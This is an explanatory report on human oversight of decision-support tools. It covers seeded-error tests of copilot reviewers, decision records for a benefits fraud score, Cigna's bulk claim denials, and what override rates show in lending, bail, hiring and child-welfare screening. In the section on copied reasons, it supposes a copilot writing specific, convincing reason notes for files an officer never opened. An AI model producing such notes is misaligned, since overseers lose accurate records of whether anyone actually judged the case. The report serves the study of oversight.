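A good intervention raises the hit rate without making people reject much more good work. The clerk with a d′ of 1.9 could raise their hit rate from 60% to 80% only by becoming more suspicious, but would reject about one good letter in seven instead of one in twenty. Many experiments on AI errors measure only trust or overall accuracy, so their results cannot show whether people became better at telling good work from bad or simply more suspicious.

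**Warnings** have the weakest support. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed ambiguous cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students who saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes changed their answer 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the rest. Both diagnoses were plausible, so the trial measured willingness to take advice rather than error detection. The students were also sceptical to begin with, so the warning had little room to reduce how often they changed their answers.

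More detailed warnings can lower trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with cards that described the risks of using language models for health information. Among 500 participants, the cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on AI. Participants who knew more about AI gained confidence, while those who were less fond of analytical thinking lost some. No one had to find an error, so the study doesn't show whether a clerk who read such cards would catch more false fees or only like the copilot less.

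**Training** in general AI literacy has a similar gap in its evidence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who role-played the training of a language model rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did, and trust fell in both groups. Neither result shows that anyone got better at spotting mistakes. Practice on the copilot's actual errors, followed by a debrief, is more promising, but the lender would have to test that too.

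Explanations have mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

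The figures on wrong advice do not support that conclusion. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25–31% of the time when it came with almost none. When they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified, they followed a wrong first choice 63–80% of the time. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain answer and 65% for the first choice on the list). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of reasoning was no longer significant, though they point out that this also excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. The benefit may therefore have come largely from better advice.

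An earlier study reported by McKnight's Senior Living also found that explanations gave clinicians little protection from AI errors. A systematically biased AI model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that was not significant. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research on people, notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the fee clause makes checking easy in a way that a paragraph of the copilot's reasoning about the fee does not.

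**Cognitive forcing** makes people think before they see or accept an answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. A clerk would do this by noting "no fee" before opening the draft. Forcing people to think afterwards may work less well. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a seeded error. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, and a third had to do both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

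The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, significantly fewer than the "what if" group, which missed the most, but not significantly fewer than the control group. False alarms did not differ significantly between any of the groups. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of a correct verdict (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues still recommend the assumptions prompt, but their two analyses conflict, so the experiment does not show that it helps. Participants rated the "what if" prompt as more helpful, which is another reason to distrust satisfaction scores.

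Warnings about a particular output look more promising than warnings about AI in general. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

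That is the clearest improvement in any of these trials, but the published summary does not separate errors caught from good advice rejected, and the trial cannot show which cue helped. Physicians may also come to rely on the light and miss any error that the other models share. The lender could get a similar warning more reliably from ordinary software that compares each amount in a draft with the loan agreement.

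None of these recent trials establishes that a measure raised the hit rate without raising false alarms. The lender can run its own tests to compare the best candidates, which are deciding first, making sources easy to check and flagging particular drafts. It would need about 150 seeded errors in each group, or eight clerks with 20 errors each, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 75%. It would need more if clerks differ greatly in skill.

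### Objections to testing

Planting errors in people's work and recording what they miss is a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend the method and call the planted errors "canaries", acknowledge that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. The lender should therefore tell clerks about the tests before they start, including what it will record and who will see the results. It could show individual scores only to the clerk and the trainer, give managers team figures, and delete the individual scores after the next round. It should not use individual scores to decide pay or discipline. It can't promise that the scores will have no consequences, because a clerk who keeps missing serious errors should not go on approving letters alone. But the first response can be a break, a change of task or more training, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

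People may also behave differently when they know about a test. If seeded errors appear unpredictably throughout the year, any extra care also benefits real letters. But if clerks slow down for a special test, the result is misleading. The lender can check by comparing how long clerks spend on each letter in test weeks and in other weeks. If they take three minutes in test weeks and 90 seconds otherwise, the measured hit rate is a best case. An independent reader should also recheck a random sample of letters already sent to see how many real errors got through.

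The third objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Clerks who earned a bonus for their hit rate could reject every doubtful letter, or warn each other about this month's errors. A manager who wanted a good team score could plant easy errors. The lender should attach no bonus to the score and always report hits and false alarms together. Someone outside the department should draw the errors at random from a large, regularly refreshed collection. The lender can then check the test against the sample of sent letters. If the hit rate climbs from 60% to 90% while just as many real errors reach borrowers, the clerks have probably learned to recognise the planted errors.

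## What should be recorded when a person accepts or overrides a recommendation?

When an officer decides a real case with a decision-support tool, the organisation needs to record at the time what the officer saw, thought and did, so that it can judge the decision later. It may be months before anyone finds out whether the recommendation was right, whereas the tester in a seeded-error test already knows which drafts are wrong.

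### One flagged claim, from first view to outcome

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool that scores claims for fraud risk. A part-time cleaner has declared earnings of £620 a month, but in March an extra £1,300 arrived in her bank account. The tool scores her claim 82 out of 100 and recommends suspending her payments. An officer can suspend them, keep paying while asking her for evidence, or keep paying and close the matter.

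The officer first reads the file with the score hidden and records a first view, which is to keep paying but ask about the £1,300. This reduces anchoring. If the officer ends up agreeing with the tool, the first view is also the best sign of whether they would have reached the same decision alone. The EDPS suggests asking for a prior decision in non-urgent tasks as a way to detect automation bias. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Recorded first views would have shown how often officers would have chosen the same risk level without it.

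Hiding the score does not help much if every file that reaches the officer is flagged, because the officer then knows roughly what the recommendation will be. The office can mix in some unflagged files. If one file in five is unflagged, officers have a quarter more files to read, but their views on those files may also reveal fraud that the tool misses.

Next, the software locks the first view and displays the score, the recommendation and the grounds for it. The grounds here are the £1,300 and an address that appears on eleven other claims. The officer looks up the address and finds it is a hostel, which explains the other claims. An officer who saw only the score of 82 would have had to trust it or ignore it. A persuasive explanation can also make people accept a wrong recommendation, so the grounds should be facts the officer can check.

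The officer then overrides the recommendation by deciding to keep paying and ask for evidence. According to the EDPS, even the colours of a display can prompt an operator to accept too hastily, so the three options should look alike on the screen, with none selected in advance. The software should also require a separate decision on each claim, so that nobody can approve fifty suspensions with one click.

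The officer records a reason straight away: "Address is a hostel. £1,300 unexplained, letter sent 2 April." A reason written before anyone knows the outcome is more trustworthy than one written for an appeal. The colleague who picks up the file next week can also see from it what still needs checking.

A second officer may then review the claim, which can expose the first officer's habits or blind spots. The EDPS describes two kinds of review. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, both people decide without knowing each other's answer, so the first cannot influence the second. The office could require a sequential review before any suspension, because a suspension might leave somebody without rent money, and run parallel reviews on a random sample of all decisions. The cleaner's claim falls into the sample, and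 the second officer also chooses to ask for evidence.

Five weeks later the cleaner sends a letter showing that the £1,300 was the refund of the deposit on her old flat. The office adds this outcome to the record. Without outcomes, the office could count how often officers disagreed with the tool but not how often they were right to. It also has to record how certain each outcome is. If it had suspended her payments and she had never replied, her silence would not have confirmed fraud, because she might have been ill or given up.

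### The full record

This layout is a suggestion, not a legal standard.

| Field | What to store | Entry for the cleaner's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Case and model version | Claim number, date, version of the model, score that triggers a flag | Claim 20417, 2 April, model 3.2, flag at 75 |
| What the officer was shown | Score, recommendation, grounds and warnings, with the data as they stood that day | 82; suspend; £1,300 payment; address on eleven other claims |
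| First view | The officer's choice before seeing the recommendation, and how sure they were | Ask for evidence; fairly sure |
| Final decision | The option chosen, and whether it matches the recommendation | Ask for evidence and keep paying; override |
| Reason | A code, plus free text that includes a fact from the file | "A ground has an innocent explanation"; note about the hostel |
| Time taken | Minutes before and after the recommendation appeared | 11 before, 6 after |
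| Person and authority | Who decided, and what they may decide alone | Officer 114; may ask for evidence, needs a second signature to suspend |
| Second review | Who reviewed it, whether they could see the first decision, and their result | Officer 131; could not see it; same decision |
| Later outcome | The result, its date, how the office knows and how certain it is | Claim correct; 7 May; letter about the deposit; confirmed |

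The software can fill in most of this. The officer only has to enter the first view, the decision and the reason.

The office should save a copy of the data and the screen the officer saw, because the claimant's file will change and a link to it won't preserve them. It should record the time spent before and after the officer sees the score separately, because an officer who spends eleven minutes on the file before seeing the score has worked differently from one who spends ten seconds. Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry, and corrections should be added as new entries with their own dates.

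### Choosing reason codes

Free text explains one decision well but is slow to search, while codes let the office count reasons across thousands of decisions. A short list might contain:

- the evidence on file supports this decision
- the tool used wrong or outdated data
- a ground has an innocent explanation
- important evidence is missing
- a rule or official guidance requires this decision
- the claimant's circumstances include something the tool does not consider
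- I could not assess the recommendation, so I followed it
- other.

Most of these codes can apply to agreements as well as overrides. An officer might suspend a claim because the evidence supports it, or because a rule requires it. "I disagree with the tool" is not on the list because it only repeats the decision.

Officers need a code for following a recommendation without being able to assess it, even though it may seem to invite laziness, because they will sometimes be in that position and would otherwise pick a false code. They will use it only if they can do so without being punished. If they use it often for one type of claim, they need better evidence or training, or the office should stop treating their approval as a safeguard. The office should also read the entries under "other" regularly and add a code when the same explanation keeps appearing.

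### Why agreements need reasons too

If the benefits office asked for a reason only when an officer overrode the tool, the most harmful errors would go undocumented. A claimant who lost her payments because an officer accepted a false flag would find no reasoning in her file. The office would have a careful explanation for a claimant whose payments continued because an officer rejected a flag, but that claimant is unlikely to appeal. Many organisations would be tempted to record reasons only for overrides, since agreement seems to need no explanation. In its advice on training, the EDPS mentions explanations only for rejected outputs.

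A rule like this also rewards agreement. Suppose an officer handles 24 claims a day at 18 minutes each, and an override takes three extra minutes to explain. Explaining six overrides takes 18 minutes, as long as one claim. An officer who never disagrees can finish one more claim a day than an officer who overrides six recommendations, and will look more productive to any manager who counts claims. Having to justify a decision also suggests that it is suspect. A hesitant officer may conclude that the office expects agreement, even if the policy encourages independent judgement.

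The remedy is to ask for the same code and short note whether the officer accepts or overrides the recommendation. If the office wants fuller reasons for some decisions, it should choose those decisions by how much harm they could do. Suspending payments would then need a longer explanation than continuing them, whatever the tool recommended. At 30 seconds per note, the officer with 24 claims spends 12 minutes a day writing notes, and the office should allow for that time when it sets caseloads.

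### What overseers asked for on the screen

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with twelve people who had experience of marking tests in psychology or computer science. They checked marks that an AI system had given to student answers, then designed a better interface on paper. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They came to see this as inefficient and the goal as unachievable, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless.

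The researchers identified four needs among participants: to know their role and responsibilities, to understand how the AI reached its marks and where it tended to fail, for their work to make a difference, and to have some contact with other people while doing it. Participants' designs let users sort answers by the AI's confidence, find students just below the pass mark and share odd answers with colleagues on a "Board of Shame". Some groups gave the AI a human name or drew it as a penguin. The researchers warn that a human-like system may meet a social need but increase bias.

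The researchers also suggest showing overseers the effect of their interventions, such as how many students passed because of them. The benefits office could do this with its outcome field. If the officer hears in May that the cleaner's claim was correct, they can learn from the override as well as record it. Officers should also hear about the claims they suspended wrongly, so that they learn from their mistakes as well as their successes.

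Two groups of participants left out the "accept" button and kept only a button to finish the whole task, to stop themselves from re-marking every test. This would not suit the benefits office, where a person is supposed to decide every flagged claim. Without an "accept" button, nobody could tell whether the officer had approved a claim or never opened it. The design makes sense when an overseer checks a selection of results and lets the others stand.

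The workshops show what a small group of people wanted. The researchers did not test whether the paper designs would help anyone catch more errors, and the task lacked the pressure of a case where somebody's income is at stake.

### Authority, time, workload and blame

A good form for recording decisions cannot make up for bad working conditions. The EDPS argues that organisations have to give overseers real authority, enough time, a manageable workload and protection from unfair blame.

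People lack authority over a system when they can comment on it but not change what it does. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In the benefits office, the record should list what each officer may decide alone.

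The time an officer needs depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS contrasts checking that a photograph shows a person driving with deciding whether that person is committing an offence. Confirming that an address is a hostel takes a minute, but working out whether two claimants live together as a couple may take an afternoon. A single target for all flagged claims would leave too little time for the hard ones. The office can set more realistic targets from the times in its own records, provided second reviews first confirm that the recorded decisions were sound. Otherwise the targets may be based on rushed work.

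A heavy workload can keep people from using a formal right to override. The Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides also had excessive caseloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to depart from the algorithm's category. Guidelines matter because an adviser who is unsure whether an override is allowed can easily agree with the algorithm instead.

Fear of blame also makes officers more likely to accept recommendations. According to the EDPS, operators may hold back from overriding a recommendation because it could later turn out to be correct. An officer who rejects a recommendation to suspend a claimant is on record as having overridden the tool if the claimant proves to be a fraudster, whereas an officer who suspends an honest claimant can say that the tool recommended it. The office should therefore judge both decisions by what the officer could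 reasonably have known that day, which a copy of the screen helps to establish. When something goes wrong, the EDPS advises looking at alerts, procedures and system design before asking why one person failed to stop it.

### The bulk denials at Cigna

Patients have accused the US health insurer Cigna of having doctors sign off on decisions that software had in effect already made. The process, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks each billed test or treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna pays matching claims automatically and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor it employs, who can approve a denial.

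In March 2023, after an investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor described signing 50 in ten seconds.

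One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that the patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, had a deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. ProPublica found a corporate document estimating that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so an insurer that treated every unchallenged denial as correct would badly overestimate its accuracy.

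Cigna called the reporting inaccurate. It says PxDx is simple code matching without algorithms or AI, and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It also says the review doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, and that a physician can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. According to Cigna, 94% of the claims that go through the process are paid automatically, but that figure does not show how carefully doctors reviewed the rest. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports the company's position that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

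For oversight, what the doctors did before they signed matters much more than whether PxDx counts as AI, because a doctor can approve the output of a simple list as carelessly as that of a neural network.

The courts have not yet answered this question. Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six named plaintiffs, but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), those claims continued because Cigna required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna disputed the figure of 1.2 seconds and stated that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code,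 the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

According to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two. Later that month, both sides proposed new deadlines in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would ask by 29 October 2026 to represent everyone affected, and Cigna would file its opposition by 11 January 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

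A record like the cleaner's would settle much of this argument, because it would show how long each claim was open, what the doctor saw and why the doctor agreed. The monthly scorecards ProPublica describes showed how fast each doctor had cleared PxDx cases, but not whether the doctor had used judgement in deciding them. Cigna has given the plaintiffs nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, so more detailed records may exist.

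### Using the record for appeals and fault-finding

A claimant who appeals needs to know what the office relied on. The EDPS recommends explanations that let people understand, review and challenge a decision. The cleaner can't respond to a letter that cites only "risk indicators", but if it mentions the £1,300, she knows which document to send. The record can also help show whether an officer took a meaningful part in the decision, which affects whether the data-protection rules for automated decisions apply.

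The same records can reveal faults in the tool. Suppose that in one month 60 officers' notes mention hostels, all on claims scored by model 3.2. The tool is probably treating shared addresses as suspicious without allowing for hostels. The office should tell the developer, but it also has to find the hostel residents whose flags officers accepted, because some may have wrongly lost their payments. It can find them only if it also kept full records of the cases where officers agreed with the tool.

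Sampling makes this kind of check practical, but the EDPS warns that it usually detects harm after it has occurred and may miss errors in unselected cases. The sample should therefore cover different groups of claimants and include more of the high-risk decisions. When the office finds a fault in the sample, it should search all its records for other people affected.

### Copied reasons and staff surveillance

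Busy officers will reuse text. If "evidence supports recommendation" appears 200 times in a week, the notes no longer show that anyone read the files. Officers may honestly give the same reason for similar claims, so repetition doesn't prove carelessness. Requiring officers to include one fact from the file, such as a date or an amount, makes thoughtless copying harder and gives a second reviewer something to verify. The office should not let a copilot write the reason, since the copilot could produce a specific, convincing note for a file that the officer never opened.

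Timing data can do more harm than copied notes. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that Cigna tracked every minute its staff doctors spent deciding whether to pay for care. Debby Day, a former medical director there, was catching errors such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day says her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job.

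Careful reviewers will often look slow, so a manager who ranks officers by speed may push out the ones who find the most errors. The benefits office should use review times mainly to set caseloads and to notice decisions made too quickly for anyone to have read the file. It should give individual officers' times the same protection as copilot users' scores on seeded-error tests. Review times are also imprecise, since a file may stay open while the officer is at lunch.

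### Training a model on mistaken overrides

An override shows only that an officer disagreed with a recommendation, so retraining the tool as if every override were a correction can teach it officers' mistakes. Suppose officers overrode 400 recommendations last year and a parallel review, followed by further enquiries, finds that 100 of the overrides were mistaken. A developer who used all 400 would train the tool on 100 wrong answers. If officers were too suspicious of a particular group, the retrained tool could learn that suspicion and apply it to every claim.

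Mistaken agreements are just as dangerous and harder to notice. If an officer accepts a false flag because of automation bias, and the developer counts the agreement as confirmation, the model's error enters the training data as a correct answer. The office should therefore train the model on confirmed outcomes where it has them, and otherwise on cases that two people decided independently. It should leave out claims marked "unresolved" and those where the officer admitted to following the tool without being able to assess it.

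Even confirmed outcomes are a biased sample, because the office investigates mostly the claims that the tool flags. A model trained only on these outcomes would learn little about fraud among claims with low scores. The office can correct for this by also investigating a small random sample of all claims. It should keep some of those cases out of the training data and use them to compare the new model with the old one before any officer sees the new model's recommendations.

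## What do override rates show about the quality of oversight?

The override rate is the share of a tool's recommendations that people reject or change. It measures how often they disagree with the tool, but not whether they are right to. Two reviewers can have the same override rate even if one cuts the tool's errors by 40% and the other nearly doubles them. Managers may still be tempted to use the rate to grade oversight, because an organisation with good decision records can calculate it in minutes.

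### Two underwriters with the same rate

Suppose the lender's scoring tool recommends approval or refusal for 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate *e* of 10%. An underwriter overrides some of the wrong recommendations (the hit rate, *H*) and some of the right ones (the false alarm rate, *F*). Wrong recommendations make up a share *e* of the total and right ones make up 1 − *e*, so:

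override rate = *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*

A careful underwriter has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 3.3%. A colleague overrides one recommendation in ten at random, so both of the colleague's rates are 10%.

| | Careful underwriter | Random underwriter | No underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides among 100 wrong recommendations | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Overrides among 900 right recommendations | 30 | 90 | 0 |
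| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong final decisions | 60 (6%) | 180 (18%) | 100 (10%) |

When there are only two possible decisions, overriding a right recommendation always produces a wrong one. The final errors are therefore those the underwriter misses plus those the underwriter adds:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *e*)*F*

If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and an underwriter overrides 10% of its recommendations, the final error rate could be anywhere from zero, if every override corrected an error, to 20%, if every override replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one. When a decision has three or more options, the underwriter can also replace one wrong answer with another.

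The lender needs to know what share of the overrides are right. If *r* is the override rate and *q* is that share, each right override removes an error and each wrong one adds an error, so:

final error rate = *e* + *r*(1 − 2*q*)

An underwriter therefore makes fewer errors than the tool alone only if more than half of their overrides are right. The careful underwriter is right in 70% of overrides and the random one in 10%. This calculation counts all errors equally, so a lender that considers a reckless loan much worse than a wrongful refusal should give reckless loans more weight.

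In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts from software at a large US medical centre that warns doctors and other prescribers about the drugs they order. Prescribers overrode 78% of the alerts about patients' kidney function and 77% of those about allergies. When the researchers reviewed a sample, they judged only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides.

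### What a low or falling rate can mean

IMDA advises organisations to track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. It warns that a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping and short response times may signal automation bias or fatigue. The advice is also sensible for scoring tools if managers treat these figures as a reason to investigate.

A low override rate may mean that the tool is nearly always right or that the cases are easy. It may also mean that people lack the authority to disagree, as in the EDPS's example of Polish employment advisers.

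People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges already had access to defendants' risk scores. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that decisions without money bail then rose by 10 to 15 percentage points for these defendants, although the risk predictions had not changed. A likely reason is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if the defendant commits another crime.

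Some judges may have ignored the scores before 2011, but allowing for this only reduces the estimated effect on borderline cases from 7.6 to 6.2 points. The relative increase for borderline cases is less certain, at 50% in Albright's March 2024 draft and 30–40% in the abstract Albright published through the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the careful underwriter's rate drops from 10% to 6%, or 60 overrides per 1,000 recommendations. The tool may have improved and now get only 40 recommendations wrong. With the same skill as before, the underwriter overrides 28 of those and 32 of the 960 right ones, which leaves 44 wrong decisions. Or the tool may still get 100 wrong, and the underwriter may be tired and override only 40 of those and 20 of the 900 right ones, which leaves 80 wrong decisions.

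The improved tool would have made only 40 errors by itself, so even in the better result, the underwriter's review added errors. Their false alarms now outnumber the errors they catch, which happens for anyone with these hit and false alarm rates once the tool's error rate falls below about 4.5%. A reviewer can therefore start to do harm as the tool improves, without becoming any less careful.

Other data can help the lender distinguish a better tool from rubber-stamping.

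| Evidence | If the tool has improved | If underwriters are rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of a sample | The tool makes fewer errors | The tool makes as many errors as before |
| First views, recorded before the score appears | They match the recommendation more often | They differ as often as before, but underwriters abandon them |
| Seeded errors | Underwriters catch as many as before | Underwriters catch fewer |
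| Response times | They fall mainly on simple files | They fall on difficult files too |
| Timing of the change | It follows a model update | It follows a rise in caseloads or a new target |

Both can happen at once, since people tend to check a more reliable tool less. Independent review is the most useful evidence because it measures the tool's errors directly. The other rows can help identify where to look.

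Response times are more useful for detecting bad oversight, as in ProPublica's reporting on Cigna, than for confirming good oversight. Their variation between files is often more informative than the average. An underwriter who spends two minutes on every application, however complicated, is more worrying than one who spends 30 seconds on most of them and ten minutes on one in six.

IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ greatly from the norm. The lender should first check whether chance or caseload explains the difference. An underwriter whose long-run override rate is 10% will usually override between 4 and 16 of any 100 recommendations. An underwriter who handles applications from self-employed people may have good reason to disagree with the tool more often.

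### The outcome nobody sees

To judge an override, the lender needs to know what would have happened without it. It eventually learns whether the applicants it approved repay, but not whether those it refused would have. It can therefore identify underwriters who are too generous but not those who are too strict, which gives a nervous underwriter a reason to refuse.

Bail decisions have the same problem, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large US city. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all, some or none of the detained defendants would have behaved well.

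**Blind second review**, a parallel review in which the tool's recommendation is also hidden, is usually the easiest solution. Suppose the lender reviews all 100 of the careful underwriter's overrides and a random 300 of the 900 agreements. The second underwriter supports 70 of the overrides and finds that the tool was wrong in 10 of the 300 agreements, which suggests about 30 missed errors among all 900. The tool therefore made about 100 errors, of which the first underwriter caught 70. The other 30 overrides were mistaken, out of about 900 cases the tool got right, so the false alarm rate is about 3.3%. If the lender reviewed only the overrides, it could tell whether they helped, but not how many errors the underwriter had missed.

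A second opinion can also be wrong, especially if both underwriters had the same training. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) distinguish diagnostic tasks, which have an answer that people could in principle know, from predictions, which are always uncertain. A second underwriter may be able to establish that a payslip is forged, but can only estimate whether an applicant will keep up repayments for five years.

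**Random assignment of cases** lets researchers compare decision-makers who receive similar people. In the bail study, the court's rota assigned judges to defendants more or less by chance. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 17% of those released miss court or are arrested again. At the same release rate, the algorithm would have released the 80% with the lowest risk scores, including some people this judge detained. To estimate how those people would have behaved, the researchers looked at other judges who released nearly everyone in that low-scoring group. If 15% of the group missed court or were arrested again under those judges, the algorithm would have done two percentage points better than the first judge. Comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill at prediction from leniency.

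When no judge had released nearly everyone, Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the trend across the judges they had. This method needs a lot of data. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to rely on. A lender with six underwriters would learn little about any one of them this way.

**Outcome audits** provide some of the missing evidence. The lender could randomly approve one in fifty of the small loans it would otherwise refuse, leaving out people who plainly could not afford them, and see who repays. It would lose some money but learn how often its refusals are mistaken. Such an audit is unacceptable where a mistake could lead to violence or child neglect, so researchers in those settings have to look for chance events that produce a useful comparison.

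### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

One such accident happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of future harm, based on records such as earlier contact with child welfare. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

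A software fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with staff's decisions up to December 2017.

Staff overrode 34% of the "mandatory" labels, and 43% of those the tool should not have shown. They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. After investigation, more than half of the cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Staff therefore seem to have recognised many families who needed help, even when the score was too low.

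Staff could still use the telephone call itself and open the original records, neither of which the fault affected. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these mattered most, and they note that staff who start work with the tool in place may not do as well. The corrected score was a better prediction but did not prove what was happening in a home, and nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases that staff dismissed.

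Even so, the study shows why a high override rate does not necessarily mean that staff are being stubborn. A manager who saw staff overriding a third of "mandatory" labels might have tightened the rules, and so removed a protection against a fault that nobody had yet found.

### Recruiters and judges who did worse than the tool

Overrides can also remove much of the benefit of a good tool. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could hire whomever they wanted, and the researchers counted an exception each time a manager passed over an applicant for someone with a lower rating.

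Workers stayed longer after companies introduced the test. This mattered because half of them left within 99 days, and they spent several weeks of that time in paid training. But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation above average was associated with stays about 6% shorter, even after the researchers adjusted for location and the mix of applicants. In the companies that measured output, the researchers found no evidence that these workers produced more per hour.

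The companies could not observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed, but some applicants whom managers passed over got a job at the same company in a later month. Those with green ratings stayed about 14% longer than the red-rated people whom managers had hired ahead of them. They also stayed about 4% longer than the yellow-rated exceptions, but that estimate is too imprecise to prove much. The comparison only partly makes up for the missing outcomes, because people hired later may differ from those never hired. Hoffman and colleagues also had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices after a green-rated applicant turned the job down.

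In the bail study, judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

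The better and weaker judges overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a search for unusual override patterns would not have told them apart. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

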